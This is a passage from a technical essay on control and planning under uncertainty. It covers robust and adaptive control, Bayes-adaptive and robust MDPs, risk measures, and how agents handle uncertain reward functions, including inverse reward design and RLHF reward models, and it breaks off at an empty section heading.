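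Stein (2003), in *Respect the Unstable*, calls the quantity under the integral "dirt" and compares the control engineer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but not get rid of it. Stein argues that hardware behaves predictably only up to some finite *available bandwidth*, so the engineer has to fit the dirt below that limit and cannot spread it thinly over an infinite range of frequencies, as theory would allow.

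Balancing a stick on one's hand illustrates the limit. A stick of length L falls at a growth rate of √(g/L), where g is the acceleration of gravity, and Stein puts a human's available bandwidth at 10 to 15 radians per second. At 12 radians per second, the lowest achievable peak sensitivity is about 2.3 for a one-metre stick and 13 for a ten-centimetre stick. The reciprocal of the peak is the safety margin, the smallest change in the loop's response that can make it unstable. It falls from 0.44 for the longer stick to 0.07 for the shorter one. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (2016) adds that where the person looks on the stick also matters.

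Stein applied the same calculation to the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings whose instability grew at a rate of about 6 per second. With an available bandwidth of 40 radians per second and good performance up to 3, the peak sensitivity is

exp((6π + 3)/40) ≈ 1.73

A peak above about 1.31 no longer guarantees the 45-degree phase margin that military specifications usually require. The phase margin measures how much extra delay a loop can tolerate. According to Stein, design teams blamed one another for years before they accepted that the aircraft itself was the problem.

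Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, rechecked the calculation at NASA and found a mistake in the bandwidth. Stein had attributed the limit of 40 to vibrations of the airframe, but these began at about 70. Using 70 in the formula gives a peak of only 1.37. However, a detailed model of the aircraft at Mach 0.9 has a peak of 2.7 and a phase margin of 35 degrees, so Stein's conclusion still holds despite the wrong bandwidth. The formula is useful for a first check, but its result depends heavily on the bandwidth, which is hard to determine.

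### Adaptive control

Robust control keeps the same controller for the whole range of possible models. *Adaptive control* adjusts the controller while the system is running, which should allow better performance once the data have narrowed the range. By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved that several adaptive methods were stable, assuming that the engineer knew certain features of the system's structure. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) tested what happens when that assumption fails.

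Their controller calculated its command as

u = k_y·y + k_r·r

where y is the measured output and r is the target. An adaptation rule changed both parameters in proportion to the tracking error times the corresponding signal. The engineer's model of the system was simple: left alone, the output decays at a rate of 1 per second. The simulated system also contained a fast, heavily damped vibration that the model omitted.

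With a constant target of 2 and a sinusoidal disturbance of size 0.5, the output seemed to settle, but the adapted parameter k_y kept drifting until the loop became unstable. The adaptation rule causes this drift because it adds up the product of the error and the measured signal over time. The disturbance appears in both, and the product of two sine waves of the same frequency generally has a nonzero average, so the parameter grows without limit. A smaller disturbance only delays the failure. The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance's size, so halving the disturbance makes that time four times as long.

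In a commentary printed with the paper, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström blamed the problem on uninformative data. For a constant target, the output settles at the right level whenever k_r + k_y = 0.5. The pairs (k_r, k_y) = (1.5, −1) and (18.5, −18) both satisfy this, but the omitted vibration makes the loop unstable once k_y falls below about −17. There was no way to tell a good controller from an unstable one using the data, and the disturbance pushed the parameters along the line between the two pairs.

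In an earlier report with the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence because instability was highly likely. In the milder 1985 version, they accept that a sufficiently varied target signal may prevent some of the failures, and recommend "safety nets" such as a stable backup controller. Åström suggested checking whether the data are informative and, if not, either adding a test signal or switching off the adaptation. Another remedy is to limit the parameters' values. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues prove that a method of this kind is robust to unmodelled dynamics, provided that the sensors measure all the states in the model.

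### Acting in order to learn

Adding a test signal makes control worse in the short run, so the controller has to weigh the loss against what it learns. Alexander Feldbaum, a Soviet control theorist, described this trade-off in the early 1960s and called it *dual control*, because each action both steers the system and probes it.

Suppose the next state is x + b·u, where x is the current state, u is the control action, and b is an unknown constant equally likely to be +1 or −1. The state starts at 1, and the goal is to minimize the expected sum of the squared states after each of two steps. A controller that looks only one step ahead chooses u = 0, because the expected square of the next state is 1 + u². This reveals nothing about b, so the controller chooses u = 0 again, and the total is 2. A dual controller might choose u = 0.1, which moves the state to 1.1 or 0.9 and reveals b. Its second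 action then brings the state exactly to zero, for an expected total of 1.01.

When measurements are noisy, the controller needs a larger probe and may have to repeat it. Solving the problem exactly means planning for everything the controller might learn later, which is feasible only for small problems. Engineers therefore tend to use simpler rules, such as adding a little random noise to the commands.

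In one example, Lee and colleagues measure how informative the data are about an unknown parameter when the controller is already optimal. The information is 18.6 units without probing, 20.4 with probing noise of size 1, 194 with size 10, and 17,600 with size 100. The smallest amount of noise hardly helped, and an amount large enough to help a lot would be unacceptable on many real machines.

### Learned models and guarantees

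The same paper gives a lower limit on the cost of learning an LQG controller from recorded data. With one unknown parameter and N recorded runs, any learning method has an expected extra cost of at least

H/(4·N·F)

for some system close to the true one, once N is large enough. F is the information in each run, and H measures how sharply the cost rises when the parameter is wrong. Estimating the parameter and then designing the controller as if the estimate were exact leads to an extra cost of about H/(2·N·F). A cleverer method could therefore at best halve it.

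Lee and colleagues then apply the formula to a relative of Doyle's example. When the sensor noise and the effort weight both equal σ, H is about 2,048/σ^(3/2). Making σ a hundred times smaller raises H a thousandfold, so the engineers need about a thousand times as much data to keep the extra cost the same. The lowest possible cost, by contrast, approaches a constant as σ shrinks. Better sensors and a smaller penalty on effort make this system harder to learn, because they lead to an aggressive controller that relies on fine details of the model.

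These results concern average cost. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* also guarantees stability for a learned model, but only if the model error is below a threshold that depends on properties of the true system, which the engineer does not know exactly. To guarantee that the state will stay within safe limits, the engineer needs a bound on the model error that they can use in calculations.

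*Tube-based predictive control* uses such a bound. In ordinary model predictive control, a computer plans several steps ahead with the nominal model, applies the first action, measures the result and plans again. The tube version adds a feedback rule that keeps the real state close to the planned one, and it tightens the limits on the plan to leave room for the remaining deviation.

Suppose that the drone must stay within 2 metres of its path. Within that range, the error in a can push it at most 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 metres per step. Let z be the planned position and v the planned correction, and let the drone apply

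u = v − 1.1(x − z)

Under the nominal model, the feedback cancels the previous deviation, so the drone is never more than 0.6 metres from the plan. If the plan stays within 1.4 metres, the drone stays within 2 metres. The band of 0.6 metres on either side of the plan is called the tube.

Learning can make the tube narrower. If flight data show that a lies between 1.0 and 1.2, the deviation is at most 0.2 metres and the plan may use 1.8 metres. But the guarantee holds only if a is in that interval. If a is 1.4 and the plan keeps the drone at 1.8 metres, the drone will be at 2.34 metres one step later.

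### Choosing the cost weights

So far the goal has been fixed, whether as the matrices Q and R or as a limit of 2 metres. In practice, engineers seldom know the right values of Q and R in advance. They pick some weights, simulate the controller, look at the response and adjust the weights until the behaviour looks right. For the drone, with q = 1 and a nominal a of 1.1, different effort weights give these optimal controllers:

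| Effort weight r | Gain k | Factor per step if a = 1.1 | Factor per step if a = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 1.03 |

Each of the three controllers is optimal for its own cost function. An engineer who finds the first too jerky and the third too sluggish will settle on something near the second. The engineer is handling uncertainty about the objective informally, by treating the weights as guesses at an unwritten idea of good behaviour and using each simulation to improve them. This process usually ends before the machine goes into service, and the final weights do not indicate how unsure the engineer was.

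Engineers may also adjust the weights either to fit the goal or to allow for errors in the model. An engineer might reject r = 10 in favor of a smaller value because the owner wants a faster response, or because the drone would drift away if a were 1.4. The noise settings can also be used to allow for model errors. Lee and colleagues mention the old remedy of adding "fictitious" noise, which engineers know is not there, to the model. This makes the controller less fragile, but it performs somewhat worse on the original objective.

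In the more modern, automated design methods that Stein describes, the engineer chooses the shape of the sensitivity curve by setting weights, and a computer does the calculations. Engineers can also revise the safety requirements. Grauer reports that the X-59, NASA's quiet supersonic aircraft, had trouble meeting the usual robustness requirements in parts of its flight range. Those requirements were written for military aircraft in general and for their whole service life, so engineers worked out lower ones that suited the X-59 and its mission.

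This makes the final weights a poor guide to what the designer wanted. Inverse optimal control, which infers a cost function from a controller's behaviour, could recover r = 1 for the drone, but that value would not show whether the engineer chose it to save energy or because of doubts about a.

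## How do planning and reinforcement learning handle an unknown environment?

If the transition probabilities of an MDP are known, a computer can find the best policy by working backwards. Let V(s) be the largest total reward that an agent can expect from state s onwards. It satisfies the *Bellman equation*

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′|s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. *Dynamic programming* solves this equation, for example by starting with a guess for V and applying the right-hand side again and again until the values settle.

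Reinforcement learning deals with cases where the environment's probabilities are unknown. The data may come from a simulator, live interaction or a fixed record of past behaviour. A common approach is to estimate the probabilities and then plan as if the estimates were exact. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach model-based and reports that, for MDPs with finitely many states and actions, such methods can use all three kinds of data as efficiently as possible. But when the agent has little data, its estimates are still poor, and the plan makes no allowance for their errors.

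For example, a delivery robot can take the road, which makes the delivery worth 6.5, or a shortcut through a gate, which makes it worth 10 if the gate is open and nothing if it is closed. The robot knows these values and is uncertain only about whether the gate is open.

### Planning with beliefs

Suppose the gate is open today with probability 0.7. The shortcut has an expected value of 7, so the robot should take it. Now suppose the robot has a camera that is right 80% of the time. The camera reports an open gate with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. After that report, the probability that the gate is open rises by Bayes' rule to 0.56/0.62, or about 0.90, and the shortcut's expected value rises to 9.0. After a report of a closed gate, the probability falls to 0.37 and the robot takes the road. With the camera, the robot's expected reward is 8.07, up from 7, so using the camera is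 worthwhile if doing so reduces the reward by less than 1.07.

A *partially observable MDP*, or POMDP, extends this calculation to many steps. The agent cannot see the state, but it receives observations whose probabilities O depend on the state. It keeps a *belief* b, which gives a probability to every state. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

b′(s′) ∝ O(o|s′, a) × Σ P(s′|s, a) b(s)

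with the sum over the previous states s. The sum predicts where the system has gone, and the factor O corrects the prediction in the light of the observation. Karl Johan Åström, who later commented on the adaptive control experiments, showed in 1965 that the belief contains everything from the past that matters for the decision. A POMDP is therefore an MDP whose states are beliefs:

V(b) = max over a of [R(b, a) + γ Σ P(o|b, a) V(b′)]

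where R(b, a) is the expected immediate reward and the sum runs over the observations. The designer does not have to add a bonus for curiosity. An action that only gathers information earns nothing now but leads to beliefs with higher values.

The separation principle of LQG control does not generally hold for POMDPs, because the agent may choose an action for the information it will reveal. The computation is also much harder. Even with two states there are infinitely many possible beliefs, and practical programs usually compute values for a sample of them.

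### Unknown probabilities as part of the belief

The robot may also not know how often the gate is open. Suppose that it is open each day with the same unknown probability p, that every p from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, and that the robot sees the gate only when it takes the shortcut. After finding the gate open m times and closed n times, the robot should give it a probability of

(m + 1)/(m + n + 2)

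of being open next time. The two counts are all it needs to remember.

A *Bayes-adaptive MDP* adds counts of observed transitions to the state, in general one for each combination of state, action and next state. The agent does not know the true transition probabilities, but it can calculate how likely each change in the counts is. The enlarged problem is therefore an ordinary MDP, and its optimal policy explores exactly as much as the prior justifies.

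On the first trip, the shortcut has an expected value of 5, against 6.5 for the road, so the robot should take the road if it has only one trip. If it has more, an open gate would raise the estimate to two thirds and the value of the next shortcut to 6.67, while after a closed gate the robot could go back to the road. Working backwards through all the possible counts shows that the robot should keep to the road if it has five trips or fewer. With six trips, it should try the shortcut, because the trial lowers the expected value of the first trip by 1.5 but raises the total expected value of the other five by 1.55.

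This is dual control solved exactly, which is seldom possible for larger problems. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, notes that finding the policy with the best average result is NP-hard even with two equally likely models, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. One popular shortcut, *posterior sampling*, goes back to William Thompson in 1933. The agent draws one model at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if that model were true, then draws again.

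### Planning against an adversary

Now suppose the designer says only that p is between 0.6 and 0.8. The shortcut is better than the road if we use the midpoint, which gives it a value of 7, but worse if we use the worst case, which gives it a value of 6.

A *robust MDP* applies the worst-case criterion at every step. The agent chooses a policy, and an imaginary adversary chooses the transition probabilities from an uncertainty set to make the return as small as possible. The *robust Bellman equation* is

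V(s) = max over a of min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where 𝒫(s, a) contains the possible distributions of the next state. Repeated application still works, and each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. The extra work is the minimisation. With an interval for each probability it is easy, because the adversary simply moves as much probability as the intervals allow to the worst next states.

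### Why the adversary must choose separately for each state

The equation lets the adversary make a new choice at every state. This is legitimate if the uncertainty set is *rectangular*, which means that a choice of probabilities at one state does not restrict the choices at other states. (The equation above also separates the actions within a state. If one unknown quantity affects several actions, the agent may have to randomise between them.)

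Suppose the shortcut has two gates and one gatekeeper, and the more time he spends at one gate, the less he has for the other. The first gate is open with probability p, which is again between 0.6 and 0.8, and the second is independently open with probability 1.4 − p. Both are open with probability p(1.4 − p), which is at least 0.48, so the shortcut is worth at least 4.8.

Dynamic programming starts at the second gate, where the worst probability is 0.6 because p could be 0.8. At the first gate, the worst probability is also 0.6, but because p could be 0.6. Multiplying these gives 0.36, or a value of 3.6. If the road were worth 4, the robot would take it, although the shortcut guarantees more. The calculation uses a different value of p at each gate, and it cannot avoid this because it summarises everything beyond the first gate in a single number that does not record which value of p produced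 it.

Grand-Clément proves that, for a closed convex uncertainty set, dynamic programming gives the right guarantee for all rewards, starting points and discount factors only if the set is rectangular.

Without rectangularity, even computing the worst-case return of a fixed policy is NP-hard. One proof uses a network in which an agent earns 1 whenever it passes through a particular node. The adversary chooses the probabilities of moving between nodes, which must add up to 1 both into and out of each node. The agent stays away from the reward longest if the adversary can send it through every other node once before it returns. Deciding whether the network contains such a tour is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is known to be NP-hard.

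Designers therefore often enlarge the set until it is rectangular. The guarantee still holds but is weaker, falling, for example, from 4.8 to 3.6. The small-gain test is too cautious for much the same reason.

### Between the average and the worst case

A designer who thinks that maximising the average is too risky and that maximising the worst case is too cautious can use a *risk measure*, a rule that turns a distribution of results into one number. If every p between 0.6 and 0.8 is equally likely, the expected value of the single-gate shortcut is spread evenly between 6 and 8. *Conditional value at risk* is the average of the worst fraction α of these values, which is 6 + α. It equals the overall average, 7, when α = 1 and approaches the worst case, 6, as α approaches zero. The robot takes the road if α is below 0.5. Another common measure, *value at risk*, is a percentile of the distribution.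 The tenth percentile here is 6.2, so a robot using it would also take the road.

Both calculations concern ignorance about p. A designer can also apply a risk measure to the randomness that remains when p is known. If p is 0.7, the worst half of trips by the shortcut earns 4 on average, because three fifths of those trips end at a closed gate.

*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) examines which risk measures allow dynamic programming when the transition probabilities are unknown. It considers measures that depend only on the distribution of returns and never fall when every return rises. If the unknown probabilities stay the same throughout, only the worst case and the best case satisfy a Bellman equation in every problem, even if the uncertainty is independent from state to state. If new probabilities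 are drawn at each step, the average also satisfies one. Value at risk and conditional value at risk fail in both cases.

Averaging over unknown probabilities at each step can give the wrong value when those probabilities are fixed. In one example, a process earns 1 at each step and then continues with a fixed but unknown probability X, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With a discount factor of 0.5, the average return is 2 ln 2, or about 1.386, but a Bellman equation that averages over X at each step gives 1.333. The results differ because a process that is still running after several steps probably has a high X, while the equation uses the original distribution of X at every step.

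Conditional value at risk fails partly because a Bellman equation requires the risk of a sum of independent quantities to equal the sum of their risks. Two independent quantities seldom have their worst results together, so the average of the worst tenth of outcomes for their sum is usually better than the total found by averaging each quantity's worst tenth separately and adding the two averages.

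The theorem covers only values that depend on the state alone. A Bayes-adaptive MDP avoids the problem by including the belief in the state, and Benyamine and colleagues mention similar extensions for handling other risk measures, though these make the planning task larger. Their result suggests that the worst case is popular in this field partly because it is easy to compute, which is a weak reason to think it reflects the right amount of caution.

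### Learning the uncertainty set from data

The range from 0.6 to 0.8 usually comes from counting transitions and calculating a confidence interval for each probability. To be 99.9% confident that all the intervals are right, the designer has to divide the permitted 0.1% chance of error among them. With a thousand unknown probabilities, each interval can have only a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, so it must be wide or based on a lot of data.

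Many transition probabilities have common causes. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) gives the example of a Mars rover that receives commands through two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, the chance of success is a weighted sum of the channels' unknown reliabilities, with known weights. An interval for any transition's probability therefore also limits the reliabilities. If one reliability is between 0.6 and 0.8 and the other is between 0.8 and 0.9, the chance of success at a position that depends equally on both is between 0.7 and 0.85, even if the rover has never been there.

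They compared this method with ordinary intervals on the same 100,000 simulated trajectories. In a rover problem with 191,868 states and six unknown parameters, the ordinary intervals put the best policy's probability of success between 0 and 0.797. The new method narrowed that range to between 0.488 and 0.515, and took 115 seconds rather than 92. Because the shared parameters make the uncertainty set non-rectangular, they had to enlarge the set before solving the problem. The calculation did not finish within two hours when they used a tighter enlargement.

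The improvement depends on a correct formula for the weighted sums. If the formula is wrong, the intervals may be inconsistent and leave no possible reliabilities. With a correct formula this happens at most 0.1% of the time, so it is a useful warning that the formula is wrong.

Independence between the parts of a system can also help. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2025) learns a separate uncertainty set for each part, such as each computer in a network where a computer's risk of failure depends only on its neighbours. The paper reports that this can reduce the data needed by orders of magnitude.

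### Training in randomised simulators

Trials on real machines are slow and can break things, so engineers often train policies in simulators. A simulator's friction, weights and delays never quite match the real ones. In *domain randomisation*, the engineer picks a range for each of these properties and draws new values at random for each training episode, and the policy learns to do well on average across those ranges.

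In 2018, researchers at OpenAI used this method to train a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to one target position after another. They varied the simulator's physics, sensor noise and other features. On the real hand, the resulting policy completed a median of 13 turns in a row, compared with 2 for a policy trained without random physics and 0 for one trained without any randomisation. Training with randomisation took about 100 years of simulated practice instead of 3.

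The policy had a memory, and after it had handled a simulated block for a few seconds, the researchers could usually tell from its internal state whether the block was larger or smaller than average. The policy had apparently learned to identify some features of its environment while it worked, much as a Bayes-adaptive agent would.

Randomisation aims for good average performance, so a dangerous but rare setting has little influence on the policy. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025) plans for the worst case instead. It adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which plans by simulating many possible futures, to use the lowest value over uncertainty sets around the simulator's transitions and rewards. The error in the estimated value shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of simulations, as in ordinary tree search. The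 method did better than the ordinary version when the simulator was wrong, though only in two small test problems, a betting game and a walk across a slippery grid.

### How the agents respond to evidence

Suppose p is either 0.6 or 0.8, and the robot will make many trips. A Bayesian robot that gives the two values equal probability takes the shortcut, which is worth 7 on average. If it finds the gate closed twice, the probability of an open gate falls to 0.64 and the next shortcut is worth 6.4 on average. That is less than the road is worth, but the robot may take the shortcut again if it has enough trips left to benefit from what it learns.

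A robust robot takes the road from the start and never sees the gate, however many trips it has ahead. The worst-case criterion considers only the case where p is 0.6, in which each trial loses 0.5 on average. If p is really 0.8, the robot gives up 1.5 on every trip. Minimax regret would count this loss and favour some trials. However, the robust robot always gets 6.5 per trip, while the Bayesian robot can do worse if p is 0.6, especially if its prior was too optimistic.

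A robust agent does have a reason to learn if it can do so without giving up reward. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent chooses between two actions at every second step. One action always leads to a reward of 1 and the other to none, and the adversary decides which is which before the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent without memory can guarantee an expected total discounted reward of only 2.37, by choosing at random each time, while an agent that remembers the result of its first choice can guarantee 4.29.

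This advantage disappears if the adversary may also choose probabilities in between. The adversary then makes both actions succeed half the time, so past outcomes give the agent no useful information and the best guarantee is again 2.37. Grand-Clément proves that for every closed, convex and rectangular uncertainty set, some policy without memory achieves the best possible guarantee. The assumptions that make robust MDPs easy to solve therefore also remove the agent's reason to learn while it acts.

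In practice, engineers update the uncertainty set outside the planning problem and then solve the problem again. Schnitzer and colleagues do this whenever the number of observations for some state and action has doubled. While collecting data, they use the policy that would be best if the most favourable model in the set were true, so the agent visits places that might turn out well. They plan for the worst case only when computing the final policy. If the robot's gate were open on 75% of the observed days, the lower end of an ordinary 95% confidence interval would exceed 0.65 after a little over 70 observations, and a new robust plan would then use the shortcut. Until then the robust plan keeps to the road, so those observations have to come from another policy.

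## Is an uncertain goal just one more unknown quantity?

The planning methods described so far assign probabilities or ranges to facts about the environment. A designer could treat the goal the same way, by listing possible reward functions and giving each a probability. But an agent that maximises expected value can then replace the list with the average reward function and plan as if the goal were known.

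### The averaging argument

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), proved this for MDPs. Let R be the unknown reward function, and let d(s) be the discounted number of times that an agent following policy π can expect to visit state s. The policy's expected return is

V(π, R) = Σ d(s) R(s)

The visits depend on the policy and the environment but not on R, so averaging over the possible reward functions gives

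E[V(π, R)] = Σ d(s) E[R(s)] = V(π, E[R])

The best policy for the mean reward function is therefore also the best policy under the whole distribution. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as minutes of delay and metres of lawn crossed, the agent needs only the mean weights. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the same policy also minimises expected regret. Regret is measured against the best achievable return under each reward function, which doesn't depend on the agent's policy and so doesn't affect which policy is best.

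Averaging works less well for unknown transition probabilities. It gave the wrong value for the process that continues with a fixed but unknown probability, because the return depends on powers of that probability. Returns never depend on powers of the reward, so in this respect an uncertain goal is easier to handle than an uncertain environment.

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) apply the result in practice. They train a neural network to predict the rewards for new tasks, using examples of behaviour paired with known rewards. With a squared-error penalty, the ideal prediction is the mean reward given the behaviour. They prove that, under standard assumptions and with enough data, planning with the predicted rewards gives the best possible average result, even though the network does not represent uncertainty about the rewards.

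The argument holds only if the agent maximises expected value and gets no further evidence about the goal in time to use it. The transition probabilities must also be known, or at least independent of the goal. The possible reward functions must share a scale, or their average has no clear meaning.

Finally, the agent must average the reward functions, not a parameter inside them. Suppose a tenant is comfortable only within one degree of an ideal temperature, which is equally likely to be 18 or 22. Setting the thermostat to the average ideal, 20, leaves the tenant uncomfortable in either case. An agent that averages the two reward functions would choose 18 or 22, which gives the tenant a 50% chance of being comfortable.

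### The value of asking

On a dry day, the delivery robot needs 5 minutes to cross the lawn and 8 minutes to take the road. Suppose that with probability 0.3 the owner minds a crossing as much as 20 minutes of delay, and otherwise does not mind at all. Crossing is then equivalent to 5 + 0.3 × 20 = 11 minutes on average, so the averaging robot takes the 8-minute road.

Now suppose the robot can ask the owner, which takes 1 minute. It will then cross if the owner does not mind and take the road otherwise, for an expected cost of

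1 + 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 8 = 6.9

Asking is the best option and would be worth up to 2.1 minutes, or only about 1.4 minutes if the robot misunderstands one answer in ten. Asking is worth more if the answer also holds for later deliveries.

The mean reward is enough for choosing a route but not for deciding whether to ask the owner. If the owner definitely minds crossing as much as a 6-minute delay, the mean cost is still 11, but asking is worth nothing.

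Let p be the probability that the owner minds. The averaging robot switches from the lawn to the road at p = 0.15. Asking is worth 17p minutes up to that point and 3(1 − p) minutes beyond it. If asking takes 1 minute, the robot should ask when p is between about 0.06 and 0.67. Asking is worth nothing if no answer could change the route, for example because the owner's dislike is equivalent to at most 2 minutes.

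The robot must also consider the right possible goals. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) describes an assistant that is unsure how Alice weighs the price of a flight against its length. The paper recommends giving some probability to every intermediate trade-off and checking with Alice before choosing. An assistant that considered only the two extremes could not properly use her answer if she said she wanted something in between.

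These calculations still use expected value. Formally, the goal is part of the hidden state of a POMDP and the owner's answer is an observation, so up to this point an uncertain goal is just one more unknown quantity. The practical difference is that evidence about the goal has to come from people.

### Caution about goals

A robot that cannot ask what its designer wants may need to be more cautious than one that maximizes average reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward function as evidence about what its designer wanted. In its example, a robot meets lava that its designer never thought of. If the robot considers lava as likely to be good as bad, the mean reward for lava is about zero, and a robot that maximizes the average may drive straight through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with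 the best worst case over a sample of possible reward functions. The version that worked best let the worst reward function differ from step to step, much like the adversary in a rectangular robust MDP. They concede that such a robot also avoids unfamiliar good things, "like a giant pot of gold".

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, propose a compromise. Their agent maximises

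λ × (average return) + (1 − λ) × (average return over the worst cases)

where λ is between 0 and 1, and the worst cases are the reward functions under which the policy does worst. In one test, a factory machine ages through four stages, and at each stage the agent can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing is cheap on average but occasionally very expensive, especially late on. With λ = 1, the agent never replaced anything. With λ = 0 and the worst 1% of 2,000 sampled reward functions, it always replaced parts in the last stage and sometimes in the two before. Intermediate values gave up a little average return for a large improvement in the worst cases. The computation is a linear program and needs no rectangularity, because the expected visits to each state are the same under every reward function.

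Philosophers disagree about whether this extra caution is rational. One objection is that maximizing expected value already leads to cautious choices when the stakes are high. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses a doctor who can treat a minor skin complaint with one of three drugs. The first partly relieves it. Of the other two, one cures it and one kills the patient, and the doctor can't tell which is which. If the two are equally likely to be the cure, and the values are 90 for relief, 100 for a cure and −100 for death, the first drug has an expected value of 90 and each of the others has zero. The delivery robot likewise avoids the lawn unless p is below 0.15. On this view, the robot in the lava example has a bad prior, and a designer who thinks unfamiliar terrain is usually harmful should build that into the prior.

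In reply, one can point out that expected utility theory does not require an outcome twice as good to have twice the utility. A designer can apply a curve that flattens out at high returns and maximise the average of the result, which makes the agent risk-averse in an orthodox way. Averaging only the worst cases is more radical. It can violate the *sure-thing principle*, by which an agent that would choose A if some event occurred, and also if it did not, should choose A before finding out. Suppose four reward functions are equally likely, and two policies earn the following returns:

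| Policy | R₁ | R₂ | R₃ | R₄ | Average of the worst half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 10 | 9 | 20 | **6.5** |

An agent that looks at the worst half chooses B. Suppose the owner offers to say whether the true reward function is one of the first two or one of the last two. After the first answer, A scores 5 and B scores 4. After the second, A scores 10 and B scores 9. The agent would switch to A after either answer. Judged by the standard it uses before the answer, switching lowers its score from 6.5 to 5, so an agent that foresaw the switch would give up some reward to avoid hearing the answer. This is a serious fault in a machine that is supposed to learn its goal from people. For an agent that maximises expected value, hearing a free answer never lowers that expected value.

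A machine also takes risks on someone else's behalf. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lara Buchak argues that someone deciding for another person should follow that person's attitude to risk, if it is known, while Luc Bovens thinks it reasonable to be more cautious than the person would be. If Buchak is right, λ is one more fact for the machine to learn about its owner.

### Rewards have no natural zero

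Worst-case planning has another problem when the goal is uncertain. The table below gives the value of each route in minutes, measured first relative to the road and then relative to the lawn.

| Zero point | Route | Owner does not mind | Owner minds | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Lawn | 3 | −17 | −17 |
| Road | Road | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Lawn | Lawn | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Lawn | Road | −3 | 17 | −3 |

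Both versions describe the same preferences, since in each the lawn is better than the road by 3 if the owner does not mind and worse by 17 if the owner does. But the worst-case criterion selects the road in the first version and the lawn in the second. The road's expected value is 3 higher in both.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point about features. If the designer shifts the features so that one of two actions is zero on every feature, that action earns zero reward under every possible set of weights. A worst-case agent will then choose it unless the other action earns more under every set. Because the designer's choice of zero is usually arbitrary, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that "rewards need a reference point".

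The problem does not arise when only the environment is uncertain, because a single reward function then measures every outcome. Adding 10 to all its values adds 10 to every worst case, which leaves their order unchanged. With several possible reward functions, each can have its own zero point, and shifting them by different amounts can change which one gives the worst case.

More data may not resolve uncertainty about a goal. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare a language model's responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to earn a high predicted reward. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) explains that such comparisons reveal only the differences between rewards for responses to the same prompt. A reward model that added the same constant to all the rewards for a prompt would fit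 the choices equally well.

Minimax regret avoids the problem by comparing each action with the best one under the same reward function, so the constants cancel. It recommends the road, with a maximum regret of 3 against 17 for the lawn. The alternative is to choose a reference point deliberately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three:

- **The starting state.** The robot tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure.
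- **Average behaviour in the training environment.** The robot falls back on what it would have done there.
- **The other available routes.** The robot looks for a route that compares well with them under every reward function.

The second worked best, which they attribute to the similarity between their training and test environments. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation, since staying put, for instance, is a poor default for a car on a motorway.

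Brown and colleagues found that an agent may choose a different route if it measures its return relative to a demonstrator's. Their agent saw one demonstration, which crossed only white squares of a grid, and did not know how bad the red squares were. When it maximised its worst-case return, it took a shortcut through a red square, because white squares might be bad too and the detour was longer. When it measured its return relative to the demonstrator's, it avoided red entirely. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), which presents a later version of the method, notes that this comparison makes the agent treat places the demonstrator did not visit as riskier.

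Language-model developers face the same choice. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists three ways to combine the scores of several reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The last two depend on where each model's zero is set. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives an example with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first weight adds the same amount to both scores, so it doesn't affect the choice, and comparing the responses provides evidence only about the second weight. Because the first weight remains unknown, the first response's score can be arbitrarily uncertain when measured from zero, even though its uncertainty is small when measured relative to the second response.

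Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data as the reference. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses the average features of the model's responses before reinforcement learning. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) sets the average reward of the responses in the data to zero for each prompt, then takes the minimum over several estimates. These conventions make ordinary responses the reference, so a cautious model will tend to stay close to them.

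### Rewards have no common scale

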